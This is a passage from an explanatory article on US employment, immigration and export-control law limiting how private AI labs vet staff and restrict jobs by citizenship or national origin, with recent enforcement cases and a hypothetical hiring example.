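# Legal limits on background vetting and nationality restrictions for employees of private AI labs

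## Why AI labs vet staff, and which laws apply

Personnel vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during their access to sensitive work. Governments have long vetted the officials and contractors who handle classified information. In the United States, companies that build the most capable AI systems now vet staff too, but as private employers. When they ask an applicant about citizenship, relatives abroad or past conduct, they are subject to the same employment statutes as other private employers, and Congress has written no general exemption for AI. Export-control rules, however, sometimes require these companies to keep a worker away from a technology because of the worker's nationality.

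### What a lab has to protect

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A thief can also retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Labs also hold unreleased models, which are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on how labs might manage foreign employees' access. Labs have training methods to protect too, including code, choices of data, and the results of failed experiments, and researchers remember much of this.

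Firewalls keep outsiders away from these things, but some of a lab's own staff need access to do their research. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing held on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued there that China's Ministry of State Security now targets frontier model companies as well as government agencies. Stolen research would let a rival close a technical gap without spending the time and money to do the work itself. The witnesses were former officials asking for more counterintelligence resources, so they had an interest in stressing the threat. Two criminal cases give their account some support. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The authorities also accuse an OpenAI engineer, arrested in October 2026,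 of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and will probably continue to. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of how labs are responding to such threats. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to look for threats among its own employees, and says it vets staff strictly. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices, while Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter.

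Neither route depends much on the citizenship an applicant declares. Someone using a stolen American identity would pass a filter that admitted only Americans, and a foreign government can threaten or bribe a citizen. Vetting in the full sense continues after the person has started work, because a check at hiring cannot detect pressure that begins two years later.

### Security clearances and private vetting

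A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. A private company cannot grant one, but it can copy parts of the vetting procedure. Company vetting differs from government vetting in who has the power to decide and in what the investigator can find out.

| | Security clearance | Private vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency | The employer |
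| Who can start the process | A government agency, or a contractor with classified work | The employer, for any job |
| Who is eligible | US citizens, with narrow exceptions | Anyone whom the employer may lawfully hire |
| What the investigator can see | Government files, including FBI and intelligence records, plus interviews and a long questionnaire | Public records, commercial background reports, references and the applicant's own answers |
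| What a rejected person can do | Appeal within the agency; courts rarely examine the merits | Complain to an enforcement agency or sue under employment law |

The citizenship rule comes from Executive Order 12968 of 1995, which allows non-citizens only limited access, and only where an agency has a compelling reason to use their special expertise. Officials then assess the person under published guidelines, known as SEAD-4, which cover matters such as foreign influence, foreign preference and money troubles, and they resolve doubts in favour of national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a denial. A private employer that uses the same guidelines does not get that deference, so if it turns down an engineer because of family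 in Tehran, it may have to defend the decision before an agency or a jury.

Companies' limited access to information matters at least as much. A company can confirm a degree and search court records, but it has no right to search the government's counterintelligence files. It therefore won't ordinarily learn that a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant unless an official chooses to tell it.

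A lab cannot close this gap by applying for security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the process for most contractors. According to its guide for sponsors, *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, a government contracting office or a prime contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor the company's facility and show why the company needs access to classified information. DCSA then checks that the need is genuine and arises from work on a classified contract. Individual employees are cleared afterwards, and only if their work requires classified access. Model weights that a company trained for commercial customers are ordinarily trade secrets rather than classified information, even if foreign governments want them. A lab with no classified contract therefore has no basis for clearing anyone, and a lab with one can clear the people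 who work on it but not its research staff at large.

In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include help with personnel vetting. Government information could then inform a lab's hiring decisions, but those decisions would not be security clearances.

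The National Security Agency is considering rules that could require government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The agency has shared its proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply, so as of December 2026 they give a lab no legal ground for demanding a clearance.

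### The ladder of immigration status

The law treats people who work in the United States differently at almost every step of hiring, depending on their legal status. The list below runs from the most secure status to the least.

- **Citizen by birth.** Most acquire citizenship by being born in the United States, others through a citizen parent.
- **Naturalised citizen.** An immigrant who has become a citizen, usually after five years as a permanent resident. For employment purposes this person stands level with a citizen by birth.
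- **Green-card holder.** A lawful permanent resident, who may live in the country indefinitely and work for almost any employer but remains a citizen of another country.
- **Refugee or asylee.** A person to whom the government has given protection from persecution. Refugees receive it before they arrive, asylees after they reach the United States. Both may work without an employer's sponsorship. Someone whose asylum claim is still pending is not yet an asylee.
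- **Temporary visa holder.** A person admitted for a limited time and purpose. The H-1B, for jobs that require a specialised degree, normally lasts up to six years and depends on a petition from the employer. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, as Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports.

Different laws set the cutoff at different immigration statuses. Clearance rules accept only citizens, including naturalised ones. The main federal ban on citizenship-status discrimination and the export-control rules both set the cutoff roughly between asylees and temporary visa holders, so they group green-card holders, refugees and asylees with citizens. A lab that reserves a job for citizens because clearances require citizenship therefore excludes green-card holders, refugees and asylees whom export rules would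 usually have let it employ on the same terms as citizens.

### How much of the workforce is foreign

There is no public count of the foreign citizens at each AI lab. Researchers have instead measured birthplace and education, mostly among people who publish papers. These are imperfect proxies for citizenship, because a scientist who earned a first degree in Beijing may have been an American citizen for twenty years.

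The most widely quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Voices of Innovation* identified 217 leading AI scientists at US institutions from papers published between 2010 and 2021, and found that 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 people, followed by India with 14. Counting people who were only educated abroad widens the definition considerably, since a native-born American with a doctorate from Oxford would qualify. The group was also senior and mostly academic, with about 74% holding university posts while publishing. The figure is an old and indirect guide to the staff of an AI lab in 2026.

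Newer figures come from NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of those then working at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) extends the series with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Of these, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had taken their first degree there. Of those with US first degrees, 89% had stayed in the country. The researchers who stayed therefore made up about 12% of the whole sample, or roughly a third of the authors working in the United States. The other two thirds had taken their first degree abroad, about the same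 proportion as in 2019.

The only available figure on citizenship covers students. Non-citizens earned nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates at US universities, according to the *AI Talent Report*, which the Biden White House published in January 2025.

Evidence from the labs themselves is limited. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants and seven had come from China, according to a *New York Times* article republished by The Star as *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Eleven star recruits are too few to show the makeup of a company's whole workforce. Taken with the conference data, though, they make it likely that a citizens-only rule would exclude a substantial share of the people a lab most wants to hire, and that a rule against Chinese birth or education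 would exclude many who are now Americans.

### Three bodies of law

Discrimination law limits whom a lab may turn away and why. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans citizenship-status discrimination in hiring and firing, and it protects citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and asylees. The Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section (IER) enforces that ban. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin (the country or ethnic group a person or their ancestors come from). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces Title VII, and workers can sue after filing a charge with it. Section 1981, a much older statute, lets people sue over discrimination by race and, in most courts' reading, by alienage, the status of not being a citizen. States have their own discrimination laws, and California's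 Civil Rights Department enforces the main one there.

Export controls restrict who may see some of a lab's technology. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the government treats the release as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for technology with both civilian and military uses, the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers those for military items, and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations. The rules can apply to a model itself. In June 2026, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The rules can also apply to a model's output. Just Security points out that an employee who tests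 an unreleased model's knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons may elicit controlled information, even if the model itself is not controlled.

Background-check and privacy law governs how a lab gathers information about applicants and staff. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside agency. The employer must tell the applicant, get written permission and, before refusing the job because of the report, supply a copy. The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce the Act, and individuals can sue. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also requires employers to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which applicants enforce mainly through private lawsuits. Other statutes restrict particular methods. For instance,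 a federal law enforced by the Labor Department bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

### Five candidates for one job

Suppose that a private lab in San Francisco has one opening for an engineer who will be able to copy the weights of its newest model. The lab has no classified contract. Five people apply, all equally qualified:

- a naturalised US citizen who was born in China;
- a citizen of Saudi Arabia with a green card;
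- an Afghan to whom the United States has granted asylum;
- a Canadian on a temporary work visa;
- a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa.

The first and the last may share a birthplace, a university and a circle of relatives, yet their legal statuses are the furthest apart of the five. The Canadian comes from a close ally but has a weaker status than the Saudi or the Afghan. If the lab won a classified contract and found a sponsor, only the naturalised citizen could receive a full clearance. The lab can consider all five under its own vetting, but it needs lawful reasons for choosing among them.

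## Citizenship and immigration status in hiring

The rules on choosing among the five candidates by status come mostly from one section of federal immigration law, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (8 U.S.C. 1324b). It became law in November 1986, in the same act that first penalised employers for hiring people without permission to work. Legislators expected some employers to respond by avoiding anyone who seemed foreign, so they also banned discrimination. The ban protects American citizens too, and since 2025 the Justice Department has used it mostly on their behalf.

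### Which employers and workers the law covers

The ban on citizenship-status discrimination applies to employers with four or more workers, including part-timers, so it covers all but the smallest labs. The same section bans national-origin discrimination only where Title VII does not already do so, and Title VII covers employers with 15 or more workers. At labs of that size, national-origin complaints therefore go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, while citizenship-status complaints go to IER.

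Only a "protected individual" can complain of citizenship-status discrimination. The term covers:

- US citizens, whether by birth or naturalisation, and US nationals (chiefly people born in American Samoa);
- green-card holders, until they miss a deadline for seeking citizenship;
- refugees and asylees;
- two groups who received temporary residence under legalisation programmes of the 1980s.

The list does not include people on H-1B or student visas or people with pending asylum claims. A lab may reject them because of their immigration status without violating this section, but it still may not reject them because of the country they come from.

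A green-card holder loses protection by failing to apply for naturalisation within six months of first becoming eligible. Eligibility usually comes after five years, so most people must apply within about five and a half years of getting the card. Those who apply on time but have not become citizens within two years also lose protection, unless they can show that they are still actively pursuing the application. Government processing time does not count toward the two years. The rule goes back to the original 1986 text, which protected citizens and "intending citizens". The Justice Department's public fact sheet, *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision*, shortens these conditions to "recent lawful permanent residents".

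Some long-settled researchers have good reasons not to naturalise. China does not recognise dual nationality, for example, so a Chinese scientist who becomes an American gives up Chinese citizenship. One who instead stays on a green card for ten years may still work for almost anyone and still counts as a U.S. person under export-control rules, but has no claim under section 1324b if a lab rejects them for not being a citizen, though they might have one under section 1981. A lab could not easily take advantage of this, because it would have to ask every green-card holder about dates and naturalisation applications, and those whom section 1324b still protects could file charges over how it used the answers.

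The Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) defines citizenship status as a person's status as a US citizen, US national or non-citizen, including a non-citizen's immigration status. The department's fact sheet adds prior immigration status. A lab that trusts citizens by birth more than naturalised citizens is therefore discriminating by citizenship status, even though both groups are US citizens. If it treats a Saudi green-card holder worse than a Canadian one, it is discriminating by national origin, because the two have the same status under US law.

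Under the regulations, an employer discriminates if it intentionally treats someone differently because of citizenship status, whatever its explanation and whether or not it feels any hostility. If a security team excludes asylees because it sincerely fears that a foreign government will threaten their relatives, the employer has still discriminated and must qualify for one of the exceptions in the statute.

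### Hiring, firing and access to the weights

The ban covers hiring, discharge, and recruitment or referral for a fee, such as by staffing agencies and headhunters. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "hiring" to include the whole process of recruitment, selection and onboarding, so a lab can break the law before it interviews anyone, for instance by making it harder for one group to apply.

It is less clear whether a discriminatory advertisement breaks the law by itself. U.S. Tech Workers complained about Boston Consulting Group's part in a Chicago job board for H-1B holders only. On 12 August 2026 an administrative law judge dismissed the complaint, holding that such an advertisement is not a separate violation, though it can be evidence that an employer discriminated in recruiting, hiring or firing. Thirteen Republican members of Congress asked the Attorney General to reconsider the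 ruling. INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026) reports that the 60-day review period ended without intervention and that the department called the decision consistent with earlier ones. IER has nonetheless obtained many settlements over the wording of advertisements. An employer contesting such a case could now cite the ruling, but if a lab advertised for "US citizens only" and rejected a qualified asylee, the asylee could still use the advertisement as evidence of discrimination.

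Section 1324b's list of covered decisions does not include pay, promotion, assignments or access to computer systems. For example, a lab might hire an asylee as an engineer on the same terms as everyone else, then a year later let only citizens access its newest model's weights. The engineer would keep the job and salary but could no longer work on that model. On its face, section 1324b does not cover that decision. The engineer would have to bring any claim under Title VII or Section 1981, which do apply to the terms of employment.

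A lab that hires first and restricts access later can still violate the section. If it decides on the restriction while recruiting and offers the asylee a lesser post because of it, the decision is part of hiring. If the engineer's work depends on the weights and the lab then dismisses the engineer for having nothing to do, it has arguably discharged them because of citizenship status. The section also forbids employers to intimidate or retaliate against anyone who files a charge or helps with an investigation, and this rule is not limited to hiring and firing. An administrative law judge who finds a violation can order the employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, shifts or movements, and could use that power to restore an employee's access if the lab withdrew it because they complained.

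### When the law requires a restriction

The legal-requirement exception permits discrimination by citizenship status on any of three grounds:

- it is "required in order to comply with law, regulation, or executive order";
- it is "required by Federal, State, or local government contract";
- the Attorney General determines it to be "essential for an employer to do business with" a government agency or department.

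All three exceptions depend on a decision by a public authority. An employer's own judgement that a job is sensitive does not qualify, however well founded, and neither does a promise to an investor or a commercial customer. Informal advice from an intelligence officer would not be enough either, unless it reflected a legal requirement. A lab could ask the Attorney General for a determination, but that exception concerns doing business with government rather than protecting trade secrets.

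The clearest case for a citizens-only rule is a contract that requires cleared staff. If only citizens can hold clearances, the employer may reserve the jobs on that contract for citizens, but it may not extend the rule to employees who train a commercial model. Because the exception covers contract requirements, an agency that wanted only citizens on an unclassified AI project could write that into the agreement. The partnerships with "willing" companies under the June 2026 national-security memorandum would not by themselves trigger the exception, because voluntary help does not require a company to exclude anyone.

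Export controls count as law under the exception, but they rarely require a lab to reject a protected individual, because their limits on sharing technology with foreign nationals generally do not apply to protected individuals. This point is central to the Justice Department's cases against SpaceX and General Motors.

### Preferring an equally qualified citizen

A separate clause lets an employer prefer a citizen or national over a non-citizen "if the two individuals are equally qualified". The employer does not need a law, contract or security reason to do so. For example, a lab choosing between an equally qualified citizen and asylee may pick the citizen because of citizenship.

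The clause applies only to a comparison between two people, so a lab that discards every non-citizen's application unread cannot rely on it. In research hiring, where candidates differ in publications, specialities and references, a lab may also find it hard to show that two of them were equally qualified, particularly if its interviewers gave the rejected candidate the higher score. The clause allows a preference only for citizens and nationals, so it does not let a lab rank green-card holders above asylees. It also does not mention discharge, so a lab that has to cut one of two equally good engineers cannot use it to keep the citizen.

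It also protects the employer only against a charge under section 1324b. A rejected applicant could still argue under Title VII or Section 1981 that the preference concealed discrimination by ancestry, or that it itself discriminated against a non-citizen.

### Asking for documents

Every US employer must check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country and record the check on Form I-9. The worker chooses which documents to show from an official list. A permanent resident might show a green card or, like a citizen, a driving licence and an unrestricted Social Security card.

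Section 1324b bars employers from demanding more or different documents than the law requires to prove a worker's right to work, or rejecting documents that reasonably appear genuine, if they do so in order to discriminate. The regulations apply this rule to both Form I-9 and E-Verify, the government's online checking system. A worker can complain without having lost a job or money, so an employer that asks only foreign-looking recruits for a green card breaks the rule even if it hires all of them.

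The worst mistakes tend to affect refugees and asylees, whose papers are less familiar to HR departments. In June 2026 the appliance maker Whirlpool settled IER's findings that one of its sites had asked non-citizens, including a refugee, for unnecessary documents and had fired some who did not produce them. Whirlpool agreed to pay $125,000 in penalties and set up a $100,000 back-pay fund, according to the Justice Department's case list, *Settlements and Lawsuits*. Smaller disputes often end with a letter rather than a formal settlement. The department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes one in which a property manager in Virginia refused an asylee's arrival record when rechecking his right to work. The property manager offered him his job back and paid him $30,000.

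A lab may also ask for documents to find out whether export rules class someone as a foreign person. The document rule covers only requests made to verify the right to work, so it does not directly govern that inquiry, but the general ban on discrimination in hiring still applies. A naturalised citizen told IER that a staffing company had described a job as open only to citizens, asked her for proof, and withdrew its offer after she showed her naturalisation certificate. The citizens-only condition she described was unlawful. The company paid her $5,600.

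### Charges, hearings and penalties

A worker who believes an employer has broken these rules has 180 days to file a written charge with IER.

1. IER notifies the employer within ten days. The employer must preserve relevant evidence and suspend any automatic deletion of it, which at a lab would probably include recruiters' chat messages and interview scores.
2. IER investigates, with power to request documents, question witnesses and inspect premises. It has 120 days to decide whether to bring a complaint, though it may continue investigating after that.
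3. If IER does not bring one, the worker can do so within 90 days of receiving notice, provided that the charge alleged intentional discrimination or a pattern of it.
4. An administrative law judge, who belongs to a separate office of the Justice Department, hears the case without a jury and decides on the balance of the evidence.
5. The losing side has 60 days to take the order to a federal court of appeals.

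IER can also open an investigation without a charge, so a lab could face an inquiry if a government lawyer sees a citizens-only policy on its careers page. Workers can bring complaints themselves, so the lab could face one even if IER has other priorities.

A judge can order the employer to stop the unlawful practice, retrain its staff and hire the person it rejected, with or without back pay. Back pay cannot start more than two years before the charge, and the judge subtracts what the worker earned elsewhere or could reasonably have earned. If the employer had another, lawful reason for refusing the person, the judge cannot order it to hire them or give them back pay.

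The fines are small for a large company. The U.S. Code sets them at $250 to $2,000 for each person discriminated against in a first case, and $3,000 to $10,000 if the employer is already subject to more than one order. Fines for document violations are $100 to $1,000. The government adjusts these amounts for inflation, and by 2026 the maximum in a first case was $4,730. Back pay is the larger risk for a lab, because a rejected engineer might have earned several hundred thousand dollars a year.

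### The OpenAI settlement

On 4 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that OpenAI would pay $3.2 million to settle claims under this statute. The case concerned how OpenAI sponsored foreign employees for green cards, not espionage.

Employers usually sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence through a Labor Department process called permanent labor certification, or PERM. The employer must advertise the job and recruit in good faith, and it can sponsor the foreign worker only if it finds no qualified US worker. Often the foreign worker already holds the job on a temporary visa, so the employer is advertising a job it hopes that worker will keep, and it benefits if no qualified US worker applies.

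IER opened its own investigation of OpenAI on 13 August 2025, along with three others that arose from charges. The following month it began investigating Statsig, a software company that is now an OpenAI subsidiary. It found reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had discriminated in five PERM advertisements between June 2023 and April 2025, and Statsig in one recruitment in July 2025. Both companies required applicants for these jobs to apply by post, although they accepted electronic applications for other jobs. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the two companies, IER determined that the PERM process did not require postal applications.

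The Justice Department's press release about the case, *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, adds that OpenAI left the jobs off its public careers site and advertised positions on the radio late at night. The Labor Department accepts radio advertising for PERM, so the Justice Department presumably objected to the late hour. The case involved fewer than ten positions.

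OpenAI agreed to pay $1.2 million to the Treasury and to set aside $2 million for back pay, which are large sums for so few jobs. IER has settled other advertisement cases at $4,730 per advertisement, and at that rate six recruitments would have cost about $28,000. But the statute sets fines per person, and $1.2 million is the maximum fine for roughly 250 people. Neither the agreement nor the release gives the number of people used to calculate the fine. According to the release, the amount reflects the harm of shutting workers out of lucrative technology jobs, and the back-pay fund alone comes to more than $200,000 per position.

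To claim from the fund, a person must have applied for one of the PERM jobs, met the minimum qualifications and been a protected individual at about that time. Claimants do not have to show that OpenAI would have hired them in an ordinary competition. Green-card holders within the naturalisation deadline, refugees and asylees can claim on the same terms as citizens, although officials and journalists have mostly described the case as being about American workers.

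For three years OpenAI must also post PERM jobs on its careers site, accept electronic applications for them, train the staff involved and report to IER every six months. The agreement also commits OpenAI not to discriminate unlawfully by citizenship status in any hiring or recruiting, including outside PERM. If the company introduced an unjustified citizens-only rule for sensitive research before August 2029, it would violate both the agreement and the statute, though IER would first have to give it 30 days to correct the violation.

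OpenAI denied the allegations, and the agreement is not an admission. A spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case*) that the company disagreed with the findings and had settled to get on with its PERM programme, which it called critical for staff who need immigration support. The case shows how IER interprets the law and what a leading lab would pay to end the dispute, but it does not establish that the postal applications were illegal, because no judge assessed the evidence.

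### Enforcement since 2025

The OpenAI agreement is part of the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, a campaign against employers that favour temporary visa holders. The Justice Department relaunched it in January 2025. The first settlement, with the California recruiting firm Epik Solutions, came that June and cost the firm $71,916, according to a Justice Department announcement. OpenAI's was the thirteenth, and most of the others also involved technology companies, though none as prominent, according to The Star's *OpenAI pays $3.2 million in US probe over hiring foreign workers* (2026).

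Many of the targets were small staffing firms that had advertised for H-1B holders only. One of them, Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, paid $9,460 over two advertisements written by an AI tool. The PERM cases involve larger employers. In April 2026 the department filed a complaint against the software company Cloudera, alleging that it had prevented some US workers from applying for PERM jobs. In October the grocery-delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and up to $4 million to applicants and people its practices had deterred from applying. The allegation was again about posted applications, as ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026) reports, and Instacart maintained that it had complied with the law. The headline's "US-born" is too narrow because the statute protects naturalised citizens equally.

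Cases like these predate the present campaign. During the Biden administration, Facebook agreed to pay $14 million in 2021 and Apple $25 million in 2023 over similar claims. The emphasis has since changed. Claims Journal's *Instacart Settling Probe Over Foreign Worker Recruiting for $5 Million* (2026) connects the recent settlements with President Trump's wider effort to curb what he describes as abuse of visa programmes. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Civil Rights Division during the campaign, has since resigned, according to Law360's *DOJ's Civil Rights Division Leader Steps Down*.

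IER's record suggests that the government would not tolerate a citizens-only rule, even if it now wants companies to favour Americans. In December 2024, shortly before the change of administration, a Virginia recruiter, Teamed for Learning, paid $3,000 for restricting two jobs to citizens without a legal basis. Similar cases followed under the new administration. In November 2025 IER settled with Jonal Laboratories, which had shut out refugees and asylees by limiting jobs to citizens and green-card holders. In March 2026 it closed an inquiry into a Miami manufacturer and distributor after the company promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a U.S. person. IER has also continued to penalise employers that demand particular documents from green-card holders.

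The sums in these cases have mostly been lower than in the PERM settlements, and the department has publicized the cases less, but both kinds of case rest on the same statutory language. A lab would discriminate against green-card holders, refugees and asylees if it reserved jobs for citizens, and against citizens as well if it reserved jobs for visa holders.

### The five candidates under section 1324b

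The San Francisco lab has no classified contract, and nothing else in the example requires it to hire a citizen, so it cannot use the legal-requirement exception.

| Candidate | Protected individual? | May the lab reject this person because of status? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizen born in China | Yes | No |
| Saudi with a green card | Yes, unless the naturalisation deadline has passed | Only to prefer an equally qualified citizen |
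| Afghan asylee | Yes | Only to prefer an equally qualified citizen |
| Canadian on a temporary work visa | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | No | Yes |

Because all five candidates are equally qualified, the lab may choose the naturalised citizen on the basis of citizenship. This is awkward for a security team worried mainly about China, because the only candidate the statute lets it favour was born there. The lab cannot reject that candidate for having once been an immigrant, and if it rejects them because of their birthplace, it faces a national-origin claim under Title VII.

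If the naturalised citizen turns the job down, the lab may decline to consider the two visa holders, but it may not otherwise choose among the remaining candidates by status. It cannot put the Saudi ahead of the Afghan on the grounds that a green card seems more permanent than asylum. It also cannot pick the Canadian over either of them on the grounds that a worker who depends on the company for a visa is less likely to leave. IER has pursued employers for this kind of preference for temporary visa holders since 2025.

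A lab may reject both a Canadian citizen and a Chinese citizen because they need temporary visas. But if it hires the Canadian and rejects the Chinese citizen, the need for a visa can't explain the difference, and the lab will have to show that its reason was something other than national origin.

The lab also cannot easily avoid the problem by hiring the Afghan engineer and withholding the weights, because the advertised job includes being able to copy them. If the lab offers a version of the job without that access because of the engineer's asylee status, the engineer could argue that it refused to hire them for the job they applied for.

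## National origin, race and alienage

Section 1324b doesn't protect visa holders, and on its face it doesn't cover a decision to withhold model weights from a current employee. Title VII, Section 1981, and the employment laws of California and New York cover both situations, but only for certain grounds of discrimination, which differ from law to law.

### Citizenship requirements under Title VII

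Title VII bans discrimination based on national origin but does not mention citizenship. The leading case on the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied for a job as a seamstress in 1969. Farah rejected her under a longstanding policy against employing non-citizens. She sued for national-origin discrimination, relying on a guideline from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), but the Court ruled against her 8–1.

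Justice Thurgood Marshall read "national origin" to mean the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from. His strongest evidence was that federal agencies had barred non-citizens from competitive civil-service examinations since 1914, and that Congress continued to bar them from federal jobs after it passed Title VII. Marshall thought it would be bizarre if Title VII stopped Farah from requiring citizenship while Congress required the EEOC to hire only citizens.

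The facts also supported Farah. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96% of its San Antonio workforce, and the worker it hired instead of Espinoza was a citizen with a Spanish surname. The Court warned that a citizenship rule would still violate Title VII if it had the "purpose or effect" of discriminating by national origin. For instance, an employer might use the rule as a pretext for such discrimination, or hire foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background while refusing those of Mexican ancestry.

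Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent that people born in the United States are citizens from birth, so a citizens-only policy favours them in practice. The majority answered that Congress, not the employer, required people born abroad to naturalise to become citizens. In 1986 Congress closed much of this gap in Title VII through section 1324b. A lab that employed many naturalised Chinese and Iranian Americans could therefore defend a citizens-only rule under Title VII, as Farah did, and still lose under section 1324b.

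### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

One of the two usual forms of Title VII claim is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the trait need only be "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons. A lab that rejects an engineer partly for weak references and partly for being born in Iran has therefore broken the law. If the lab proves that it would have rejected the engineer for the references alone, a court can still issue an order against it and award legal fees, but cannot award damages or make it hire the engineer.

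In its guidance, the EEOC (2016) applies the ban on national origin discrimination to perceived origin and to association with people of a particular origin. A Singaporean could therefore sue if a lab rejected them because a recruiter took them for a Chinese national, and so could an engineer from Ohio rejected for having a Chinese spouse.

Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but exclude one group disproportionately. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A case proceeds in stages:

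1. The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it disproportionately harms people of one origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. A lab that excludes people by birthplace cannot justify the policy by proving that espionage is a serious threat.

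Title VII lets an employer openly use national origin as a hiring criterion where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) calls for reading this exception strictly. In age and sex cases, courts have required proof that nearly everyone in the excluded group could not do the job safely, or that the employer had no practical way to assess people individually. A lab could not plausibly show that nearly all engineers born in China would steal its model weights. The exception also does not include race, so it would not cover a policy against people of Chinese ancestry.

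### The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The EEOC then told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. In February 2026 its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered on 9 June that they were not. According to the Justice Department's summary, the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal outcomes could make them liable regardless of their likely intent.

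The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It also voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin (2026) in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The statute remains in force. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. An applicant can still file a charge, receive a right-to-sue notice and sue in federal court. The opinion does not bind the judge, but a lab could ask the judge to adopt the opinion's reasoning.

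The EEOC's retreat from these cases reduces a lab's risk in practice, because they depend on statistics about who applied and who was rejected. The EEOC could demand those statistics during an investigation, but an individual seldom has them before suing. Even with full disclosure, the numbers from a lab that fills thirty sensitive jobs a year may be too small to prove anything.

The EEOC still pursues intentional discrimination, but now emphasizes bias against American workers. It published a one-page document on the subject in November 2025. Proskauer's *EEOC issues updated guidance on national origin discrimination* notes that the 2016 guidance remains in effect. Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias* describes the new focus as a major break from the agency's historical approach. An engineer whom a lab rejects for being born in China has the same rights in court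 as before, but may have to bring the case without the agency's help.

### Title VII's national-security exception

Section 703(g) of Title VII excuses some decisions that would otherwise be unlawful. An employer that relies on it has to establish each of the following:

- **A covered decision.** The employer refused to hire someone or discharged them. The exception also covers referrals by employment agencies and unions.
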